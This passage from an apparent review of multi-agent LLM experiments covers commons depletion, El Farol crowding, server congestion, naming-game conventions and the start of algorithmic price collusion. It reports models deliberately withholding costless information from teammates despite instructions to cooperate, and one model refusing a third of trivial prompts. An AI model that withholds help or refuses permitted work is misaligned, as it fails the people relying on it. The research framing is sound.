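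*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with most of the original models, using three runs for each. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. Among the newer models added, DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake nearly full all year. GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month, but with the universalisation sentence the fish lasted all 12 months and each agent caught the maximum of 120 tons.

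Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the fishery task so that five housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish before the house became unlivable. They report that the mathematics was the same in both versions. Of the eleven models that played both, three survived every fishery run and eight survived every rubbish run. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns removing rubbish, as people do with chores, but they never discussed taking turns fishing.

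If the incentives really are identical, this difference must come from how the models read the two stories, perhaps because their training text contains many examples of people sharing housework. GovSim results may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a new setting, since a group that manages one resource well may ruin another that follows the same rules.

Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models, and in these groups the agents did adapt to what they read. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 the next month after a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out the danger to the lake. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted, and with three or more, none did. In the runs that failed, the heavy first catches had left too few fish for later restraint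 to prevent collapse.

These models are now old, and newer ones do better when the resource is plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the experiment where an agent starves if it cannot obtain seven units a round. Some groups could write their own laws, but the figures here are for those that could not. When the lake could spare 50 units a round and the agents needed 35 in total, 72.5 percent of runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one survivor, and in 52.5 percent nobody starved. When the lake's capacity gradually declined to 65, the figures fell to 20 and 5 percent, although the lake could still have fed all five agents if they had saved enough in the good early rounds. The starvation rule makes Rehm's results hard to compare directly with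 the original ones, but scarcity clearly remained difficult for the newer models.

### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied scarcity in smaller steps. Four copies of one model each ran a household that produced electricity by day and used it at night, with a private battery and access to a shared reserve. Each copy had instructions to maintain its own household's supply throughout the run, and to avoid buying expensive power from the grid or switching off appliances. The instructions did not include protecting the reserve or helping the others, but they included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including the household itself.

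A household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, 3 of which it can do without, and has a daytime surplus of 7.25. That leaves 2.75 kWh to find elsewhere, or 11 for the group. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. If S is its current level, K its capacity and r its rate of regeneration, it gains each day

rS(1 − S/K)

The gain peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when the reserve is empty. A group that draws the reserve below half therefore gets less back each day, and its shortfall grows.

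Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only r, which set the group's demand at between 0.8 and 1.2 times peak replacement, the reserve's largest possible daily gain. They measured depletion by the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of half full over 24 rounds. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure below is an average of ten runs.

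| Demand ÷ peak replacement | Peak replacement (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

For all three models, depletion began once demand exceeded peak replacement. When demand was 1.2 times peak replacement, the reserve practically ran out in 29 of 30 runs. Over the first 12 rounds of those runs, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times peak replacement, ranging from 1.04 for GPT to 1.48 for Gemini. These figures don't subtract what the agents put into the reserve. A household that contributes its surplus by day has to request more at night, so Gemini's figure may overstate its net withdrawals.

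The group could have avoided this with small cuts in electricity use. At the highest level of scarcity it was short by 1.83 kWh a night, so each household needed to cut only about 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could spare.

The published settings can also be used to check how much restraint the agents showed, although the paper does not do this. If every household stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and asks the reserve for whatever it still needs, then at 1.2, requests over the first 12 rounds average 1.11 times peak replacement, the reserve runs out in round 14, and the reserve gap is 0.58. The Grok groups requested 1.11 times peak replacement, emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average and had a gap of 0.576. They seem to have met each night's demand in full until the reserve was empty. The same rule keeps the reserve above half when demand is no greater than peak replacement, so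 the agents' good results in those conditions are not evidence of restraint either.

Once the reserve was empty, the four households together were 11 kWh short every night, or about 110 kWh over the last ten rounds. The Grok groups bought only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run, which implies that they covered most of the shortfall by using less electricity. These cuts were much larger than those that would have saved the reserve.

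### Was draining the reserve rational?

On Hardin's pasture, overuse is each herdsman's best choice. To find out whether the same was true here, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested households would do. Each household chose fixed proportions to contribute, switch off and request, considered only its own service, and took the others' choices as given. It gave service in the next round 0.95 times the weight of service now, so a loss 14 rounds away, about when the Grok groups ran out, would count roughly half as much as an immediate one.

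These calculated households kept the reserve above half at every level of scarcity, but at a weight of 0.90 per round they drained it. Their gaps in the two scarce conditions were 0.356 and 0.582, very close to Grok's. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion. The groups behaved like impatient optimisers, which protect the current supply but give too little weight to future supply.

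With a weight of 0.90 on the future, the calculated outcome at 1.2 is the same as under the rule of asking for everything one needs. A household that ignored the future would presumably also ask for everything it needs, so the match with 0.90 is consistent with any weight from 0 to 0.90. The match therefore doesn't measure how much the agents valued the future, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

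The comparison at 0.95 also has limits. It shows that self-interested households could settle on keeping the reserve, but finding that equilibrium does not rule out another in which they drain it. Because the calculated households use fixed proportions, rivals do not change theirs when one household leaves energy in the reserve. The calculation may therefore leave out part of the incentive to overuse, as fixed schedules did in Amir and Nannerup's fishery. The search is for only an approximate equilibrium, and the calculation assumes an endless future and a particular cost for each kind of lost service, neither of which the agents knew about.

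Even so, other results from the same study point to short-sightedness. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues let the models reason at greater length, with the same rewards and rules, Gemini's gap at the highest scarcity fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT and Grok did not improve. In another condition, the reserve refilled quickly but demand was higher, so the ratio was still 1.2. All three models had gaps of at least 0.63, far worse than the gap of 0.19 for even the impatient calculated households with a weight of 0.90.

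Each agent saw only the current state of its household and the reserve, with no record of anyone's earlier actions. It could react to a falling reserve but could not trace the fall to its own requests or learn from it. The study is therefore better evidence of how these models plan than of how they adapt.

### Users who copy what pays

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a repeated game and then turn it into a computer program. Half the requests asked for a selfish attitude, or a synonym such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one. The programs can respond to earlier rounds of a game but do not change between games. Adaptation, which is central to the experiment, happens when people change which model and attitude they use.

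The agents played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. The first was a public goods game that doubles contributions. The second was a collective risk game, in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. Only the third has a stock that can run out. Each player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much, and if everyone takes the larger share in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

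The simulated population consisted of 512 users. In each generation, their programs played four games in groups of 4 or 64. Every user then compared results with a randomly chosen other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(their payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one whose payoff is 0.1 higher about 52 percent of the time. This bias is slight, but it could accumulate over 2,000 generations. The table shows final welfare on a scale from 0, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100 percent, the highest.

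| Group size | Selection strength β | Public goods | Collective risk | Depletable resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 71% | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 4 | 4 | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| 64 | 1 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| 64 | 4 | 1% | 24% | 8% |

In the main experiment, with β = 1, groups of 4 reached 65, 57 and 91 percent, while groups of 64 reached only 4, 23 and 15 percent. This result comes closer to a social pathology than anything in GovSim or the energy study, because users who copied peers with higher payoffs produced a population that did badly.

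Willis and colleagues attribute the advantage of small groups in the public goods and resource games to group selection. If half the users choose the collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of such users by chance. These groups earn a lot, and others copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance of this is practically zero, so selfish programs nearly always have somebody to exploit and earn more than the collective programs in their group.

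Group size also changes the incentive. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4, but only one thirty-second in a group of 64. With the depletable resource, one player who takes the double share from a full stock lowers the next round's stock by about 16 percent in a group of 4 and by less than 1 percent in a group of 64. The experiment changes group size and the incentive together, so it cannot show how much of the decline comes from each.

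Stronger selection worsened the result for large groups in two of the three games. In small groups with a depletable resource, however, it raised welfare from 83 to 94 percent, even though the share of users with a collective attitude fell from 61 to 12 percent. By then, 87 percent of the population was using Gemini with a selfish attitude. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated more readily than the other models', sustained the resource in groups of 4, and earned more. The good outcome therefore depended on how Gemini interpreted "selfish", and a different set of models might not have produced it.

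Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where imitation tends to lead, not as a forecast. Real users have habits, loyalties and switching costs, and they rarely know one another's payoffs. The models were also small, and their reasoning was kept brief to save money. But the finding that large groups do badly is more secure than any single percentage, because it held at all three selection strengths and when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4.

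### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all these games an agent can gain something by overusing the resource. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* to see whether agents would then cooperate. Ten copies of a model had tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost nothing by asking for information or by sending it, since the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the total revenue of the system. An agent could not earn more for itself by withholding information.

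A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79 percent as many, o3-mini 50 percent, and o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, only 17 percent. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could ask for information and submit tasks well. When the system made the requests and o3 had only to answer them and submit its own tasks, it reached 15 percent. Gemini-2.5-Flash was better at answering requests than making them. It reached 26 percent when it had to ask and 86 percent when it had to answer.

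Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly to withholding. For o3-mini this is doubtful. In the ordinary version it sent truthful replies equal to 95 percent of the requests it received, yet its output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when the system made requests automatically. Automatic requests go to every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the volume of messages. The evidence of withholding is stronger for GPT-5-mini, whose replies covered only 45 percent of requests even in the ordinary version. Yadav and colleagues also read the agents' private reasoning and found explicit decisions to withhold, though they caution that this reasoning may be a rationalisation rather than the real explanation for a choice.

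No resource ran down in this experiment, but its result affects how the commons games should be interpreted. Some models fail their group even when they gain nothing by doing so. When agents drain a lake, the bad collective result is therefore not enough to establish that they overfished because of the incentives.

### Bad incentives or poor judgement

Better planning should reduce overuse caused by poor judgement, but not overuse caused by a bad incentive. GovSim's results point more towards poor judgement, since stronger models survived longer and a sentence stating the sustainable amount enabled several weaker ones to survive. In the energy study, longer reasoning greatly helped one of three models.

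Giving one agent the whole resource would separate the effects of sharing from those of poor management. A sole user bears all the damage it does, so if it still drains the reserve, the incentive to take at others' expense cannot be the reason. If it conserves the reserve alone but copies of it drain the same reserve together, sharing is the problem. Perolat and colleagues ran this test with their lone apple harvester. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the cause was limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve renews itself, or a failure to coordinate. GovSim's question about a single harvest is closer to this test, and the models answered it badly, but one answer does not show how a model would manage a lake for a year.

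When a group of agents depletes a resource that a single agent would conserve, the cause may be conflicting interests or a failure to coordinate despite shared interests. A team reward would remove the conflict but not the coordination problem.

Willis and colleagues' programs allow a version of this second comparison before any copying takes place. With the depletable resource, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective programs achieved high welfare at every size tested, up to 256. Those models could evidently write a strategy that conserves the resource, and the selfish instructions ruined the stock in large groups. Groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only about 50 percent of the possible welfare, so the loss came from poor judgement or poor coordination rather than selfish instructions.

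## Experiments on limited capacity and shared conventions

Agents can also waste a resource that never runs out, for example by crowding one server while another is idle. They may all adopt the same convention, which is often useful but can be harmful, depending on the convention.

### The El Farol problem

The standard model of crowding is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Brian Arthur, the economist whose work on lock-in Jensen and Lesser used, described it in 1994. Suppose 100 people would like to go to the bar on the same night each week, but enjoy it only if no more than 60 turn up. They decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

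No forecast that everyone shares can be right, because the bar is packed if everyone expects a quiet night and empty if everyone expects a crowd. A good night requires people in identical positions to behave differently. Any outcome in which exactly 60 people go is a Nash equilibrium, but nothing in the problem determines which 60. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, because choices that are rational for each person prevent the group from maximising total enjoyment.

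One solution is for everyone to go with a probability of 60 percent. Attendance then averages 60 and typically varies by about 5. This works only if people choose independently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of attendance when they do not:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of agents, p is each agent's probability of going, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as with no correlation, so attendance typically varies by about 16 instead of 5. Copies of one language model that read the same report may well choose alike, so the problem is a natural test for them.

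### Sixteen agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen language-model agents one job each. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two. When a server received too many jobs, a lottery picked which ones got through, and agents whose jobs weren't picked had to try again. Each agent had instructions to complete its own job, and none had a goal for the group.

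In one condition, the agents could see how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all twelve groups made the same choices. First, all sixteen agents chose A, and six got through. The ten rejected agents moved to B, which had been idle, and two got through. The remaining eight went back to A.

This is a short case of cycling, in which agents react to one another's last move and return to where they began. It resembles the behavior of the drivers in Chotibut and colleagues' study who swung between two roads, but these agents were not trained on the task and adapted only by reading the previous round's numbers. Every job finished before the deadline, but the average job took 2.25 rounds, when it would have taken 1.5 if the agents had filled both servers from the start. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the request counts, rejected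 agents mostly tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. The experiment had a fixed set of jobs, so it does not show whether the swings would continue if new jobs kept arriving.

Hiding the counts does not always help, however. In another condition, server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the official status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Groups using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 percent of their deadlines without the request counts and 20 percent with them. The counts showed that somebody's request to A had succeeded, so the other agents could tell that A was working again.

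### When good news crowds a server

Ezaki and colleagues set up the last round themselves to study how agents respond to such news. Nine jobs remained, A had recovered and could take six, and B could take two. The agents knew that A might recover and saw a record of one successful request there. In all 24 trials with Haiku, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs finished and B went unused. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs.

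The loss came from agents failing to anticipate one another, not from agents gaining at the group's expense. With eight others at A, an agent had a six-in-nine chance of success there but was certain to succeed at B, so crowding into A was not a Nash equilibrium. If the agents had known the capacities and the number of jobs left, the equilibrium would have been for each to choose A with 81 percent probability. They would then have completed 7.29 jobs on average, close to the maximum of 7.40 that agents can expect when they choose independently with the same probability. Agents better at pursuing their own interests would therefore have avoided most of the loss.

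Telling the agents that nine of them were still active did not change Haiku's choices. Models set to reason for longer did no better. Four of the five models compared (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent all or nearly all their valid requests to server A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but favoured the smaller one and completed 4.88 jobs.

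Crowding was harmless when only six jobs remained, or when the agents had another round in which to finish. But when A recovered to a capacity of only three, learning of the success reduced the number of jobs that Luna's groups completed from 4.71 to 3.75, even though the news was true and relevant to every agent. The share of their requests that went to A rose from 36 to 91 percent, crowding A.

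### Giving each agent a different number

All nine agents in these trials read identical text, so they all had the same probability of choosing A. Ezaki and colleagues tried to break this symmetry by adding a number between 0 and 1 to the text, without saying what it was for. In some groups all agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. Overall, both conditions used the same set of texts. The table shows the average number of completed jobs, out of a possible eight.

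| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 when the group shared a number and 158 times when the numbers differed. Its overall preference hardly changed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group no longer all making the same choice. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. It used the number to draw lots without being asked to.

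Haiku spread its requests only when it had an explicit rule. When agents with numbers below 0.22 were told to use B and the others to use A, Haiku and Sol each completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied by chance. A looser rule, which assigned those agents to B but let the others choose, improved Haiku's results but worsened Luna's, because many of Luna's free agents also chose B. When the text included a number, Opus refused to answer a third of the time. A designer would therefore have to test this remedy on each model.

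The exact percentages may change over time. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the same texts on other occasions, without the success record, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27 to 52 percent. The crowding after the record appeared was more consistent.

### Does more intelligence make crowding worse?

Johnson (2026) makes a broader claim in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* and tests it with seven agents competing for one to six places. An agent that takes a place scores +1 if demand is within capacity and −1 if demand exceeds it. An agent that holds back scores the reverse.

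Each agent contains a small language model that reads recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. From this prediction, a program calculates the probability f that demand will fit within capacity. The agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, which sets how far it follows the forecast or acts against it. Its probability of trying for a place is

d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

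Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At level 1, each agent tries with a fixed probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. At level 2, agents have identical models, and their dispositions change with results. Level 3 agents have different models and fixed dispositions. Level 4 agents also have different models, but their dispositions change. Level 5 adds a program that sorts agents into groups with similar dispositions, which Johnson calls tribes.

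When there were places for fewer than half the agents, level 1 overloaded least often. When there were places for more than about 60 percent of them, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded. The curves for all five levels crossed where capacity was near half the population. Forming groups reduced overload when places were scarce and increased it when they were plentiful. In a version with fifteen agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 percent of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 percent. Johnson attributes the benefit to agents acting together in smaller blocs. Swings in demand grow with the square of a bloc's size, so groups of three, three and one contribute 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single herd of seven.

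The crossover does not require intelligence. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and add up to 3.5. If all the models make the same forecast f, expected demand is 3.5f + 3.5(1 − f) = 3.5 agents, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. The models' forecasts differ, and the dispositions change at levels 4 and 5, but Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

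The table compares two groups that use no forecasts. Agents in the first group follow the level 1 rule, and agents in the second each flip a fair coin. The percentages are calculated from those rules and are not Johnson's.

| Places for seven agents | Overload rate when agents try at the level 1 rate | Overload rate when agents flip a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
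| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coins do worse than level 1 with three places or fewer and better with four or more, the same crossover that Johnson found. With one place, they overload 94 percent of the time, close to the 91.5 percent at level 5. Level 1 does well when places are scarce because Johnson built the right access rate into it. With more places available, the coins do well because they leave some empty, and that waste does not count as overload.

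With one place, agents at level 5 that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2 percent of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 91.5 percent of them. An agent that tries for the place can win only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without an overload, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by holding back, which earned them points for correctly avoiding a crowd but did not get them the place. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure, but in a hospital or at a charging station, a device that "wins" in this way would still have no connection or no power.

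The models in levels 3 to 5 have 124 million to 410 million weights, which stayed fixed throughout. Johnson argues that models of this size are realistic for devices that run offline. That may justify studying them, but each higher level adds components to the system without making the models more intelligent.

### The follow-up with larger models

Mori and Johnson used the same scoring with commercial models. Groups of three or four agents saw recent attendance and their own results, and knew how many agents and places there were. With four agents and two places, groups based on GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the places 72.5 percent of the time. Groups based on the smaller GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku did so 53.8 percent of the time. Agents flipping coins independently would have done so 31.25 percent of the time.

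Mori and Johnson attribute the poor results to agents reasoning alike and therefore acting together. The scoring could also explain them. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that goes wins half the time, whereas one that stays wins only when all three others go, which happens one time in eight. Each agent therefore gains by going more often. This incentive disappears when all four go about 65 percent of the time, and the system then overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as independent self-interested agents would. The situation is a social dilemma, unlike the crowding in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, because the average number of winners per round falls from 1.25 when all four agents flip coins to 1.11 when each pursues its own score.

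The larger models did worse than this equilibrium. Agents that each independently went 74 percent of the time would produce the same overload rate, so the result could come from going too often as well as from making similar choices. The comparison also does not establish that model size was responsible. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the agents' assigned personalities and the way the experiment added randomness may also have differed between the two sets of runs.

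The agents' assigned personality also had a large effect. Groups of three sharing one place overloaded it 89 percent of the time when the agents were told they were optimistic, and 25 percent of the time when they were told they were cautious. All these groups used the larger models, so a sentence or two of instructions made more difference than model size did in the other comparison.

The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents by behaviour and put 19 of the 20 from the large-model experiments with four agents into a category whose members, on average, contributed to an overload in 21 percent of rounds. But with two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so if the system overloaded in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent must have contributed in at least 54 percent. The 21 and 72.5 percent figures can both be right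 only if they come from different runs.

Communication did not fully prevent crowding either. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed twenty agents around a simulated bar with a 60 percent crowding threshold. According to Mori and Johnson's account, the agents talked and formed social groups, but attendance still hovered slightly above the threshold. Together with Ezaki and colleagues' results, this suggests that greater ability does not reliably prevent crowding, though the stronger claim that intelligence causes crowding lacks good support.

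### How a convention forms

Choosing alike hurts agents in the El Farol problem but helps them in a naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings and were told to maximise their own score, but they were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

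An agent that picks at random from ten letters matches its partner one time in ten and loses 35 points per meeting on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent earns 100 points per meeting. Groups based on three of the four models tested agreed on one letter within about fifteen rounds. Groups based on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

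All letters earn the same reward, so each should become the convention equally often. Some did so much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to each possible history. With no memory, it chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After one meeting, it nearly always repeated its letter if the two had matched and switched to its partner's if they had not. Its choices were still balanced overall.

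The imbalance appeared after the second meeting. Agents that had failed to match twice, playing Q and then M while their partners played M and then Q, next chose M 55 percent of the time. When the letters were swapped, they chose Q only 15 percent of the time. Unbiased agents would have chosen M in the first case as often as Q in the second. Because of this small advantage for M, agents matched on it more often, which led them to use it more, until the whole group used it.

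The agents are therefore unbiased only in their first choices, which are spread evenly across the options. A single model already responds asymmetrically to certain histories, but a test of isolated agents with no history would miss this.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results cannot be distinguished from models reproducing text from their training data. They also point out that in the classic naming game, agents discard all other words after a match, which in itself makes future matches more likely. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this update rule is a standard part of the game, and that the objection does not address the collective bias. The criticism weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously, since a model could have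 learned from text that repeating a successful word works. It is less clear why such text would favour M over Q only from the third meeting on.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention was. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. If there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. Otherwise it settled into a mixture of the two letters.

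The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and the letter. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 (2 percent) could overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it took 67 percent of the group to overturn a convention. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the threshold for people was about 25 percent, but the thresholds vary too much across models to give a single figure for software.

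This matters for security, since an attacker who controls a few agents might change what the rest do. Lock-in also need not be permanent, since a designer could use the same method to move a group from a bad convention to a better one, as long as the better one was easy enough to establish.

### Harmful or merely uniform?

Agreement in the naming game is useful because any shared letter gives every agent the highest possible score, and no letter scores higher than another. Local and system performance improve together, so the agreement is not a social pathology. It would count as harmful lock-in only if a designer had a separate reason to value variety.

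Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". They extracted each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where none existed. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly identical.

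In small groups, chance could decide which word they adopted. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair. Separate large groups of the same model would therefore all end up with the same convention, so having many of them would not preserve variety. Flint and colleagues still rewarded the agents equally for either word, so any harm would fall on people outside the game.

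De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, come closer to harmful lock-in. They gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others currently supported and stated its own choice. It had no memory and received no reward. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the results fitted one formula for the probability of choosing the first opinion:

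P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning towards the first opinion.

For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of the group supports that opinion, the agent chooses it just 4 percent of the time, so the minority does not grow. A group that starts evenly divided will usually move towards the first opinion, while one that starts with a large majority for the second will keep that majority. If h is 0.5 instead, an agent chooses the first opinion 17 percent of the time when 5 percent of the group supports it, so its support grows and the group moves away from the second opinion.

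When groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", those that began evenly split converged on the first, but those that began with 90 percent support for the second nearly always kept it. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group adopted the stubborn agents' position and kept it after they had gone. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's preference for renewables was too strong. Gemma groups could get stuck on the position the model did not prefer in more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs.

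These groups remain in a position they would not have reached from an even start. But "misaligned" in this work means contrary to the model's own leaning, which may not be the better view. The agents also earn nothing, so their local performance cannot improve.

A direct test of Arthur's lock-in would reward agents more for one convention than for the other, and no experiment in this group does so. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs in further work. An experimenter could let agents settle on a message format that yields 1 unit per user, then offer one that yields 1.5, and see whether they switch. The experimenter could also test for a loss of variety by disabling the prevailing format without warning and measuring how much work still got done. In the nearest existing experiment, by Willis and colleagues, users copied successful peers, and most of one population ended up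 using the same model with the same attitude. They did not test what would happen if that model failed.

### Blocking

None of these experiments tests blocking, in which an agent occupies a role that the system would do better to fill some other way. Mori and Johnson report that a quarter of their agents went without a place for an average of 73.5 rounds in a row, and that three of these got none in 100 rounds. But these agents requested a place only a fifth of the time, and every place became free again each round, so no other agent was holding a role they needed.

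Reinforcement learners may be more likely to hold on to places. Mori and Johnson cite Duncan Whitehead's prediction that learners in the El Farol problem will split into those who always go and those who never do. This fills the bar efficiently if everyone enjoys it equally. It would be blocking if some of those who stay at home would enjoy the bar much more than the regulars, but the standard game gives every agent the same payoffs. In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, an agent could guard an enclosed area and keep the others out for a long time, which is closer to occupying a role. But those agents were also equally able to harvest, so replacing one guard with another would not have improved the total. An experiment on blocking would need agents with different abilities and a way for a less suitable one to take the role first.

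## Observations of deployed software

Records of prices, trades, server traffic and edits can show that harm occurred and how large it was. They are weaker evidence of its cause, because nobody can rerun a year of petrol sales with the pricing software switched off, the way an experimenter can rerun a game without one of the agents. They are weaker still as evidence that the software learned its behaviour, because companies rarely publish their software, and a program with a fixed rule to match every price cut leaves the same record as one that learned to match them.

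A social pathology of adaptive agents requires that the agents learn, that they succeed locally, and that the system as a whole does not improve. Pricing software comes closest to meeting all three conditions and is the best-documented case.

### Simulated price competition

Economists can seldom look inside commercial pricing programs, so they interpret market data partly through simulations. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 unit to supply. In every round both sellers choose a price at the same time, and seller 1's share of the potential customers is

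q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that raises its price therefore loses some customers to its rival, while others stop buying.

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. With 100 potential customers, according to the formula, two sellers that both charge 1.93, the price that maximises their joint profit, earn 33.7 units each. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41.2 and the other earns 20. If both keep responding to each other in this way, they end up at the competitive price of 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and earn 22.3 each.

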